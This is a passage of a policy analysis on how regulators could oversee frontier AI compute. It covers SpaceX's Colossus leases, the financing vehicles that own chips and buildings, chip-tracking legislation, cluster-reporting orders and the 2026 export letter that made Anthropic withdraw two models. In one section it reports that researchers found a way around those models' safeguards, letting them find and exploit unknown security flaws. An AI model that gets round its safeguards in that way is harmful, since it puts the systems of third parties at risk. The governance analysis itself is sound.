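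The leases quickly raised SpaceX's revenue. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for the AI business, up from $2.56 billion in the second quarter. At the contract prices, Anthropic and Reflection would have paid $4.2 billion of that, which is more than half of the AI business's revenue and almost 30% of the whole company's. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, puts the leases at more than half of all SpaceX's income, but that figure matches the share of the entire AI business, which includes Grok and X. Google's full payments add about $2.8 billion a quarter from October.

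The chips that xAI's engineers use could now be leased to customers instead. Udinmwen reported in November that Musk had told the engineers wasting chips was a firing offense, and had warned that renting out compute might become more profitable than developing new AI. If SpaceX chooses the more profitable use, it could lease out more of Colossus and leave less for Grok. However, SpaceX told investors that the lease terms let it take capacity back for its own projects if needed.

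### What a customer check would find

SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements", and it supplies processors, storage and networking as well as a building. It would probably count as a provider under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. A regulator could then question SpaceX about who uses Colossus, whereas it had no provider to question when xAI kept the whole site to itself.

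The answer would be just Anthropic, Google and Reflection. All three are American, so the 2024 proposal's main duties would not apply to them, and their contracts are public anyway. A check would at most settle small matters not covered in SpaceX's accounts. For example, SpaceX's second-quarter filing identified a buyer responsible for 19.5% of its revenue only as "Customer B". The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* inferred that this was Anthropic.

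SpaceX's record of use would be more useful than the names, though how much more depends on the tenant. Assuming the chips at Colossus 2 are each a little more than twice as fast as an H100, Anthropic's 325,000 chips could perform roughly 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days at 40% of top speed. They would pass the 10^26 threshold in less than a week, so a running total would be as uninformative as it would be for Meta's rented machines. SpaceX would also see only the part of Anthropic's work that runs at Colossus.

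Google's lease reveals even less. A spokesperson described it as "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, a product that gives businesses access to Google's finished models, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. If Google uses the chips as described, SpaceX's records will contain little or nothing about the training of Gemini, which Google can do in its own data centers. The people and companies who use Gemini Enterprise have accounts with Google, so a check at SpaceX would identify only Google, itself a large compute provider.

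A regulator could learn more from usage records for Reflection than for any other customer, because Reflection was still training its models when it signed. With 18,000 of the newer chips, it could reach about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, so a provider that kept a running total might give warning of Reflection's first run above the threshold. Early warning also matters more for a developer that plans to let anyone download its models, because it cannot withdraw them after release. A regulator could ask Reflection about its plans and compare the answer with an independent figure from SpaceX's meters.

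Cursor's case shows that the distinction between customer and in-house use may have little to do with the work being done. Under the April contract, Cursor was a customer, but the two companies also agreed to improve Grok together and perhaps develop new models jointly. A customer check might have caught some of that work. By October, Fortune was listing "the Cursor acquisition" among the reasons SpaceX's AI revenue had grown. Once SpaceX owns Cursor, the same engineers can continue that work on the same machines, and SpaceX has no customer to report.

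None of this covers Grok's own training, but the leases allow a rough estimate of the computing capacity left for it. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* put the Colossus sites at about 770,000 chips in September. Subtracting the leased chips, including the estimate for Reflection, leaves around 300,000, all at Colossus 2. On the same assumptions as before, they could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days, or twenty times the threshold in the 2023 order. SpaceX also needs some of them to serve Grok's users, and it keeps adding chips.

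A regulator could make this estimate today from SpaceX's disclosures to investors and an outside count of chips, without any customer verification. The estimate is only an upper limit, and SpaceX could raise that limit considerably by ending a lease.

### Musk's claim that he can take compute back

After the Anthropic deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps" to ensure that it is good for humanity. He said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before to understand how they ensured this with Claude, and was impressed. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

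Musk was in effect describing his own customer check, with refusal of service as the penalty. In one respect it goes further than the government's proposed 2024 rule, which would not have required providers to judge how carefully an American developer behaves. But Musk has not published the questions he asked or a definition of harm. Willison assumed that Musk would personally decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

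SpaceX's summary of the contract in its prospectus contains no condition about harm to humanity. Under the terms it describes, either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the initial period, and it mentions no requirement to give a reason. SpaceX could therefore remove Anthropic because of something Claude had done, because another customer offered more, or because Grok needed the chips, without telling the public which it was. The full contract may well contain other terms. Cloud providers often keep a right to suspend customers who break their usage rules, and such a clause could come closer to what Musk described.

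Investors also have an interest in the full text of the Anthropic agreement. According to capefearadvisors, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX how it had considered whether to file the agreement as an exhibit. Companies usually don't have to file ordinary business contracts unless they depend heavily on them. Anthropic's payments come to $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

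Ninety days' notice is slow for an emergency, since Anthropic could still complete a training run of the size calculated above before it had to leave. SpaceX runs the data centers and could presumably cut off a customer within minutes, but without a contractual right to do so it might owe large damages. Losing Colossus would not shut Claude down, because Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the contract and could run the models on the machines it rents elsewhere, though with far less compute to serve its users.

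SpaceX also has commercial reasons both to end the lease and to keep it. Grok competes with Claude, so SpaceX could gain from removing a rival and give safety as the reason. But it would lose its largest known source of lease income, so it may be slow to act even on a real danger. The customer has the same right to end the lease. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tenants might leave if cheaper capacity became available. A threat to take back compute would have little effect on a tenant already planning to move.

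Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to be able to cut developers off, but as a way to enforce public rules. To use SpaceX this way against its tenants, a regulator would need legal authority over American developers and a standard that Anthropic could read in advance and challenge in court.

The same arrangement would not work for Grok. Musk's statement concerns other companies' AI, and in Grok's case there is no lease for SpaceX to end. If Grok-5 caused the kind of harm he had in mind, SpaceX would have to decide whether to stop it, and Musk is its chief executive and controls who is elected to its board.

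## Who legally owns the chips and buildings, and what lenders and sellers can check

SpaceX runs Colossus but does not legally own all the chips it uses. An investment fund owns some of them and leases them to an xAI subsidiary. Meta will be a tenant at Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana, where outside investors will own most of the buildings. These fleets are in-house because the developer controls the machines, but calling them "owned" is often wrong.

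Both arrangements use a financing vehicle, a separate company set up to own chips or buildings and lease them to the developer. The developer avoids paying the whole price at once, and the investors collect rent. The arrangement also gives an outside company a contract with the developer, which may let that company check on the developer.

### Valor and xAI's chips

In October 2025, news outlets reported a plan to raise $20 billion for xAI. Verdict described a vehicle that would raise about $7.5 billion from investors and borrow up to $12.5 billion, then buy Nvidia hardware and lease it to xAI for five years. Lenders would have a claim on the chips but not on xAI's other assets. Valor Equity Partners led the investors. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, is a close friend of Musk and sits on SpaceX's board.

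Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* that an xAI subsidiary called CTC signed its first lease with Valor that month, a second in January 2026 and a third in April. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists total payments of $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million under the three leases, or $20.2 billion in all. This total is rent, and is a different figure from the $20 billion in the original plan. SpaceX's subsidiaries had paid about $2.8 billion of the rent by the end of April.

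A fund document from the asset manager State Street describes one of these deals. Valor and its fellow investors put $1.9 billion into a new company, and lenders led by the investment firm Apollo add $3.5 billion. The company buys $5.4 billion of equipment directly from the manufacturer, holds title to it, and rents it to xAI's subsidiary for five years. The company would normally use the rent to repay its lenders before its investors take a profit. Apollo (2026) announced a $3.5 billion loan on January 7 and said that the equipment, which includes Nvidia's GB200 chips, was for xAI's second data center. State Street dates the deal to February, so the two sources may be describing separate deals of similar size.

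If each lease paid for about $5.4 billion of equipment, the rent alone would return 1.2 to 1.3 times the purchase price. Valor told investors to expect more than 22% a year if it sold the equipment after five years for a quarter of what it cost, according to LongPort's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips*. It projected almost 17% even if the chips sold only for the value of their gold and copper. The investors' returns therefore depend much more on xAI paying its rent than on the resale value of the chips.

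If CTC stopped paying, the vehicle could claim the money from SpaceX, which guarantees the leases itself or through a subsidiary. It could presumably also end the lease, take back the chips and sell or lease them to someone else. If the vehicle failed to repay its own loan, the lenders would have first claim on the chips. Equipment leases usually work this way, though SpaceX's summary of the agreements includes no terms covering default.

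SpaceX's accounts treat the arrangement as a loan. Under accounting rules, a company that transfers equipment and leases it back has sold it only if the buyer gains control of it. The vehicle may hold title to the chips, but Roytburg reports that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that CTC had kept control of them, which made Valor in effect a lender with the chips as collateral. SpaceX recorded about $4.5 billion of debt from the first deal at the end of 2025, and Roytburg put the figure at $9 billion by May 2026.

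Legal ownership can give even less control than this. In 2024 a municipality bought servers and network equipment from a company that is now part of SpaceX and leased them back to give the company a tax break. The municipality paid by issuing $700 million of bonds to the company. It became the legal owner of the servers but gained no say in what they computed.

### Meta's ventures with Blue Owl and BlackRock

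Meta (2025) announced the Hyperion venture on October 21, 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and their long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, but not chips, which Meta has to buy or lease separately. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling debt to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and others.

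The venture will lease the whole campus to Meta. The investment writer findvalue23 writes in *Study* that the leases start on June 1, 2029 and run for up to five four-year periods. If construction is late, Meta must still pay full rent, though it receives credits that it recovers over time. Meta also pays any costs above 105% of the budget.

Meta can leave at the end of any four-year period, and the venture would keep the buildings. If Meta left within the first 16 years and the buildings had lost value, Meta might owe the venture a capped payment. If Meta stopped paying rent during a lease, the venture could normally evict it, but Meta would keep any chips it owned. If the venture failed to pay its own lenders, they could probably take it over, and Meta would have a new landlord under the same lease.

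On July 28, 2026, Meta (2026) gave similar terms for its El Paso venture with BlackRock, which explain the guarantee more clearly. The guarantee's threshold starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the threshold was $12 billion and the campus was worth $9 billion, it would owe up to $3 billion. Meta expected the deal to close within days, and on July 31 the law firm Milbank (2026) reported advising on a $12.6 billion debt offering for the project. The first capacity should come online in 2028.

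| | Valor and xAI | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle owns | Chips and related equipment | Buildings, power, cooling and network connections | Buildings, power, cooling and network connections |
| Cost | $5.4 billion for one deal | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Outside investors | Valor and others | Blue Owl funds, 80% | BlackRock funds, 80% |
| Lease | Five years | Four years, renewable | Four years, renewable up to 20 |
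| Who manages the site | SpaceX | Meta | Meta |
| Protection for investors | SpaceX guarantee | Meta's guarantee of the campus's value | Meta's guarantee of the campus's value |

### What the owners and lenders know

Valor knows who its vehicle's tenant is, and the vehicle's purchase records should show how many chips it bought and of which type. A lender would normally also want to know where its collateral is. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, $5.4 billion buys about 108,000 chips. On the same assumptions as for Colossus 2, those chips could perform roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days.

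The records would not show when such a run began. Valor's lease is "triple net", which means the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes on top of the rent. Unlike a cloud provider, the owner has little reason to visit the site or meter the chips. The rent would probably be the same whether xAI spent ninety days training a model or left the machines switched off.

The owner may not know whose models run on its chips. Apollo said the equipment was for training Grok, but SpaceX has since leased part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic and other customers, so a rival of xAI could now be using some of Valor's chips.

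Meta's landlords would learn less. They know how much power the campus can supply, but Meta installs the chips and manages the property. Blue Owl and BlackRock can collect rent without having their own staff on site.

The energy company Solaris, one of SpaceX's partners, is closer to daily operations. Their joint venture, Stateline Power, owns generating equipment that SpaceX rents for its data center. Solaris holds 50.1% of the venture, and one of its subsidiaries manages the equipment. Solaris could probably see how much electricity the generators supply and whether demand rises sharply. That would suggest heavy use, but would not show whether the data center was training models or answering users.

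Valor would also make a poor independent inspector, because its funds owned about 7% of SpaceX when the company listed on the stock market. Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, told Roytburg the leases were "deeply troubling", and SpaceX did not disclose in its filing whether Gracias had stayed out of the board's vote on them. Nvidia has an interest too, because it invested in the Valor fund that buys its chips, according to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*.

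Lenders have power when a borrower breaks a contract, but they use it to protect their money. SpaceX took on so much debt when it acquired xAI in February 2026 that it breached the terms of a $1.5 billion credit line. The banks could have refused to continue the arrangement, but a month later they waived the breach and changed the terms.

None of the published terms for Valor, Hyperion or El Paso gives an owner or lender a role in AI safety. The contracts may require the tenant to obey the law, as leases commonly do, so a serious violation of a safety law might count as a breach. Even then, the investors would have to decide whether to enforce the clause, and repossessing chips takes time and could cost them years of rent. SpaceX's guarantee of the leases gives them even less reason to monitor how xAI uses the equipment.

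The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for customer checks covered companies that provide access to running machines, so it probably would not have applied to a company that leases out equipment.

Congress could write a separate rule for lessors, for example by requiring anyone who owns more than a certain number of AI chips to report where the chips are and who uses them. Such a rule could reach many developers through a few financiers. In June 2026, Apollo led a $35 billion financing for a chip platform run by Broadcom, starting with capacity for Anthropic (Apollo, 2026). Nvidia has formed six partnerships with financial institutions that aim to raise more than $500 billion, according to Paul, Weiss' *Apollo Partners With NVIDIA to Establish AI Compute Infrastructure Financing Platform*.

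A developer could avoid a rule limited to lessors by buying its chips outright. Meta's operations generate enough cash in one quarter to buy several fleets the size of Valor's first purchase. The rule would also have to cover developers that own their chips, and the government would again depend on those developers' own reports.

### What Nvidia could report

A chip seller has records of every sale, however the buyer pays. Before the chips can train anything, Nvidia, or the company that builds its chips into servers, knows who ordered them, how many, and usually where they are going. For a fleet like xAI's, sales records could answer questions that satellite images leave open, such as why SpaceX's capacity figure is so much higher than Epoch AI's.

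Nvidia does not need an export license to sell chips to an American company for use in Memphis, no matter how many it sells. US export controls cover goods that leave the United States or change hands abroad, because Congress wrote the law to keep technology from foreign adversaries. Even a small shipment to China might need a license.

Heim and colleagues suggested a registry of chip sales, but no federal registry of domestic sales appears to exist. The buyer of xAI's chips may be a financing vehicle controlled by Valor, so a registry would need to record the tenant as well as the owner. It would also need to track resales and include chips that a developer designs for itself, as Meta does. With such a registry, the government would know the approximate size of each fleet and might notice a little-known company assembling a large cluster, but it would still not know when a training run started.

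### The Chip Security Act

The most advanced US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which would help the government find chips smuggled to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. The bill would require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. The Commerce Department could choose among methods that include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips.

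The signal method usually relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns an answer that only that chip could produce. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Delays in real networks make the estimate less precise, but using several servers can narrow the area.

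The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A July news report, republished by Senator Banks' office as *Tech* (2026), said senators would add the bill to the annual defense bill. In November, the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

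The technical objection to the bill has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, has since said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

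The bill would do little to oversee Meta or xAI in the United States. The version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The committee's 2026 version has the same limit, so chips that Nvidia delivers to Memphis or Louisiana would not need a tracking mechanism. Nvidia might include one in every chip to avoid making two kinds, but the bill would not require American owners to use it.

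Extending the location checks to domestic chips would add little for Colossus, whose address is public. It would help more with a hidden cluster or with chips that a developer moved to an undisclosed site, but it would not give the government a way to stop a training run. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer by supporters of the bill, says the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch. Supporters included this protection because chip makers and their customers worry that a remote shutdown feature could fail or come under the control of someone who would misuse it.

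### What investors have to be told

For now, documents written for investors are a better public source on these fleets than any chip registry. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors, so the figures in these documents are more reliable than claims on social media. SpaceX's prospectus gave the price of the Anthropic lease because the contract was too large to leave out. Fortune (2026) calculated that the Anthropic and Google contracts together could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

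How much companies disclose depends on financial rules unrelated to AI. SpaceX had to describe its deals with Valor partly because Gracias is a SpaceX director, and companies must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. If Valor had been an unrelated firm, SpaceX might have included the leases in its total debt without naming the chips' owner.

Accounting can also make similar fleets look different. SpaceX counts its obligations to Valor as debt. Meta treats its Hyperion agreements as operating leases, and findvalue23 argues that Meta split the 20-year term into four-year periods so that rating agencies would not classify the agreements as debt. Meta's reported borrowing could therefore leave out much of the money behind its largest campuses.

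Securities rules generally require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A training run can be important for safety but too small to matter financially. Running 100,000 H100s for ninety days takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $432 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. That is about 0.3% of the low end of Meta's forecast for capital spending in 2026. Meta could complete a run three times the size of the 2023 reporting threshold without spending enough to require a separate line in its accounts.

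The information can also arrive late. CTC signed its first Valor lease in October 2025, when xAI was still a private company, and SpaceX did not publish the terms until the following spring. Companies can change what they disclose as they revise a prospectus. SpaceX removed one disclosure about its AI infrastructure during the listing process, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

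Investors who learned of a dangerous project, such as a training run at Colossus, could sell their shares but would have limited power to stop it. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing, and shareholders must take disputes with the company to arbitration.

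## Federal action that needs no cloud provider: cluster reports in 2023, model orders in 2026

The US government can also deal with a developer directly, without relying on a cloud company, a lender or a chip seller. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered anyone who held a very large cluster to report it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models. Neither action depended on whether a developer rented its chips or ran them in-house.

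### Reports from whoever holds the cluster

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, set a threshold for hardware as well as one for training runs. It required companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The duty applied to Meta and xAI just as it did to Amazon, because it covered anyone who held such a cluster, whether or not they rented it to customers.

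Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the 2023 reporting requirement covered any cluster whose machines were in a single data center, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations also had to report any training under way or planned, how they protected it from attack, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and how the model performed in safety tests. This requirement covered some training runs on clusters that were too small to be reported themselves. For example, a cluster of 32,000 H100s was below the reporting threshold for clusters, but it could pass 10^26 operations in about ninety days, and its owner would then have had to report the run.

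Both duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over American industry for national defense, including the power to collect information from companies. Unlike the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal for cloud providers, the act is not limited to dealings with foreigners, so the government could use it to question an American company about machines in Tennessee. Critics objected that Congress wrote the act to secure military supplies, not to regulate software. The cluster reports were easier to defend against this objection than the safety tests, because counting machines resembles the industrial surveys that the Commerce Department already conducted under the act.

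### Colossus at the threshold

Whether xAI had to report the first Colossus depends on what counts as an operation. A chip's speed varies with its precision, which is the number of binary digits it uses for each number in a calculation. An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is therefore:

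16-bit: 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

The order did not specify the numerical precision for measuring a cluster's computing capacity. With its first 100,000 H100s, Colossus was about 1% below the reporting threshold at 16 bits and almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. Most developers still trained with 16-bit numbers, which would have given xAI an argument for not reporting. But the order referred to a theoretical maximum, and an H100 can also train with 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit figure fits the wording better.

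| Cluster or site | H100s or equivalents | Speed at 16 bits (× 10^20 per second) | Speed at 8 bits (× 10^20 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of Meta's two Llama 3 clusters, March 2024 | 24,576 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 1.98 | 3.96 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 11.0 | 22.0 |

The order applied to individual clusters, so it would not have revealed the size of a company's whole fleet. If Meta had divided its roughly 350,000 H100s into fourteen clusters like the two it used for Llama 3, it would not have had to report any of them. It would probably have had to report its larger Llama 4 cluster, as long as all the chips were in one data center. The order did not define the boundaries of a data center, which matters more now that developers build campuses of many buildings and can link them with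 fast networks.

A fixed threshold also covers more sites as chips improve. If the chips at Colossus 2 are a little more than twice as fast as an H100, as assumed earlier, about 45,000 of them would reach the threshold at 16-bit precision. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% of its top speed, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A report that arrived when the owner first switched on the machines would therefore have given the government about a month's warning before such a run could finish.

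### The proposal for quarterly reports

On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making these duties routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have amended the bureau's rules on industrial surveys. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The proposal raised the minimum network speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, which would have made little difference to new ones because those built with H100s generally use 400.

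The reports would also have covered plans for the next six months, so a developer would have had to list a training run before it began, unless it decided on the run at short notice. Without this requirement, a developer could have started a ninety-day run just after one quarterly report and finished it around the time of the next.

The bureau could then have sent follow-up questions, which companies would have had to answer. The law firm Steptoe noted that the duty covered those "acquiring or possessing" large clusters as well as those developing models. Another firm, Hinckley Allen, wrote that the bureau expected the duty to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies". It added that companies that didn't comply risked civil and criminal penalties.

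Developers would still have been reporting on themselves, the weakness that led Heim and colleagues to turn to cloud providers. But a cluster is harder to hide than a training run. The government could have checked xAI's report on its cluster against satellite images, the site's power supply and Nvidia's sales. It would have had no comparable way to check what xAI said about its planned training. Neither the order nor the proposal's reporting duties included a power to stop a training run.

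Biden's White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to require the reports, and the bureau ran a pilot survey that year. There appears to be no public record of which companies replied or which clusters they listed, partly because the government normally keeps such answers confidential. So it is not known whether xAI reported Colossus in the four and a half months between the cluster's completion and the end of the order.

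President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hinckley Allen had expected a final rule within months of the proposal, but the bureau does not appear to have issued one. The Defense Production Act does not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could probably demand the reports again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

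No bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to revive reporting by cluster owners, and the bills that have drawn attention are mostly about models. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it. These bills could give the government a better idea of what a model can do, but not of how much hardware Meta or SpaceX has to train the next one.

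### Voluntary access before release

Trump's own approach also focuses on models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the order sets no compute threshold.

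Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order says it does not authorize a mandatory license for developing or releasing models.

Because the test is about cyber capabilities, the framework may not cover a model that is poor at hacking but dangerous in some other way, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Biden's order had asked for test results on hacking, biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

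The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that it was still secret. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

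### How the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to act without anyone's consent. Under that law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export."

The Commerce Department normally controls an item by publishing a rule. It can also write privately to a single company, telling it that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used these "is-informed" letters for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect without the public notice and comment that a new rule usually requires.

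According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic went much further. It required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late the same Friday.

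The government acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could find unknown security flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later it lifted the requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on July 1.

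Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the original letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

### Why it does not matter whose chips run the model

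Under this mechanism, the company that gives foreigners access to the model has to get the license. Anthropic uses data centers run by Amazon, Google and SpaceX, but the department addressed its letter to Anthropic. The department did not need a provider's records to find out who was responsible, or a provider to cut off service. A similar letter to Meta or SpaceX would work the same way for a model running entirely on that company's own machines.

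Both companies would find it hard to comply without shutting off access for everyone. Meta offers its Muse agent in Canada and the United States, and people worldwide use Grok on X. Even if Meta blocked every user outside the United States, it would still have to identify the foreign nationals among users inside the country, and social media accounts do not normally record citizenship.

The letter could also affect work on a model before its release. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a company might need licenses for foreign staff who develop or maintain its AI systems. If SpaceX had to keep all of them away from Grok-5, it might have to pause training. There is no public sign that the department has used a letter for this purpose. It would first have to know that the model existed and have some reason to consider it dangerous,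 and both are hard to establish from outside during a training run.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, the letter has to arrive before publication. Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), and export rules generally exempt information that is already public.

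### What Meta and xAI have signed

Apart from the June framework, the Commerce Department has testing agreements with individual developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for national security risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the department access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft for testing before release.

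Meta was then the only major American developer without an agreement to let the government review its AI. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered a New York Times report that the administration was pushing the company to join. According to Herald Business, which cited the same report, officials had exchanged confidential emails with Meta, and the other five developers had already submitted their latest models. The response quoted in the headline of Hale (2026) was *"We hope to sign the agreement soon"*.

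There appears to be no public confirmation that Meta has signed since, so it is unclear whether CAISI tested Muse Wonder before Meta released it in October. It is also unclear whether Meta or xAI has joined the June framework, because the administration has not published the framework or a list of participants.

Both companies signed a White House statement in late September, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The plan also includes oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Musk controls who sits on SpaceX's board.

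### Whether the government has the authority

Mayer Brown calls the department's use of export law on Anthropic novel in two ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only a model's weights. The department had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the software or its source code. People who use Claude over the internet receive only its answers. In June Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

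Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on these grounds. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and the case may be moot now that the department has lifted the controls. If another developer challenged a similar letter, the judge would have to interpret any unclear statute independently, as federal judges have had to do since 2024, instead of deferring to the department's view. Courts also expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic importance. A court that treated a model's output as speech might also require clear standards, a quick decision and a chance to appeal.

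The government's factual case is reasonable, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities support the claim that foreign intelligence services might exploit them. It is harder to explain why that risk required a license for every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries, when the regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the voluntary framework and the threat of export controls together amount to a license that Congress never approved. Its best evidence is that OpenAI, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and then waited until July for approval to release it widely. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*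 (2026) had objected days before the letter that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

The order's statement about licensing is narrower than Conner's article suggests when it calls the letter a stark contradiction of that statement. The order says that nothing in one section authorizes a mandatory license, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The department claimed to be using powers it already had under export law. Still, a developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would care more about what happened to Anthropic than about this distinction.

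### Secrecy and late action

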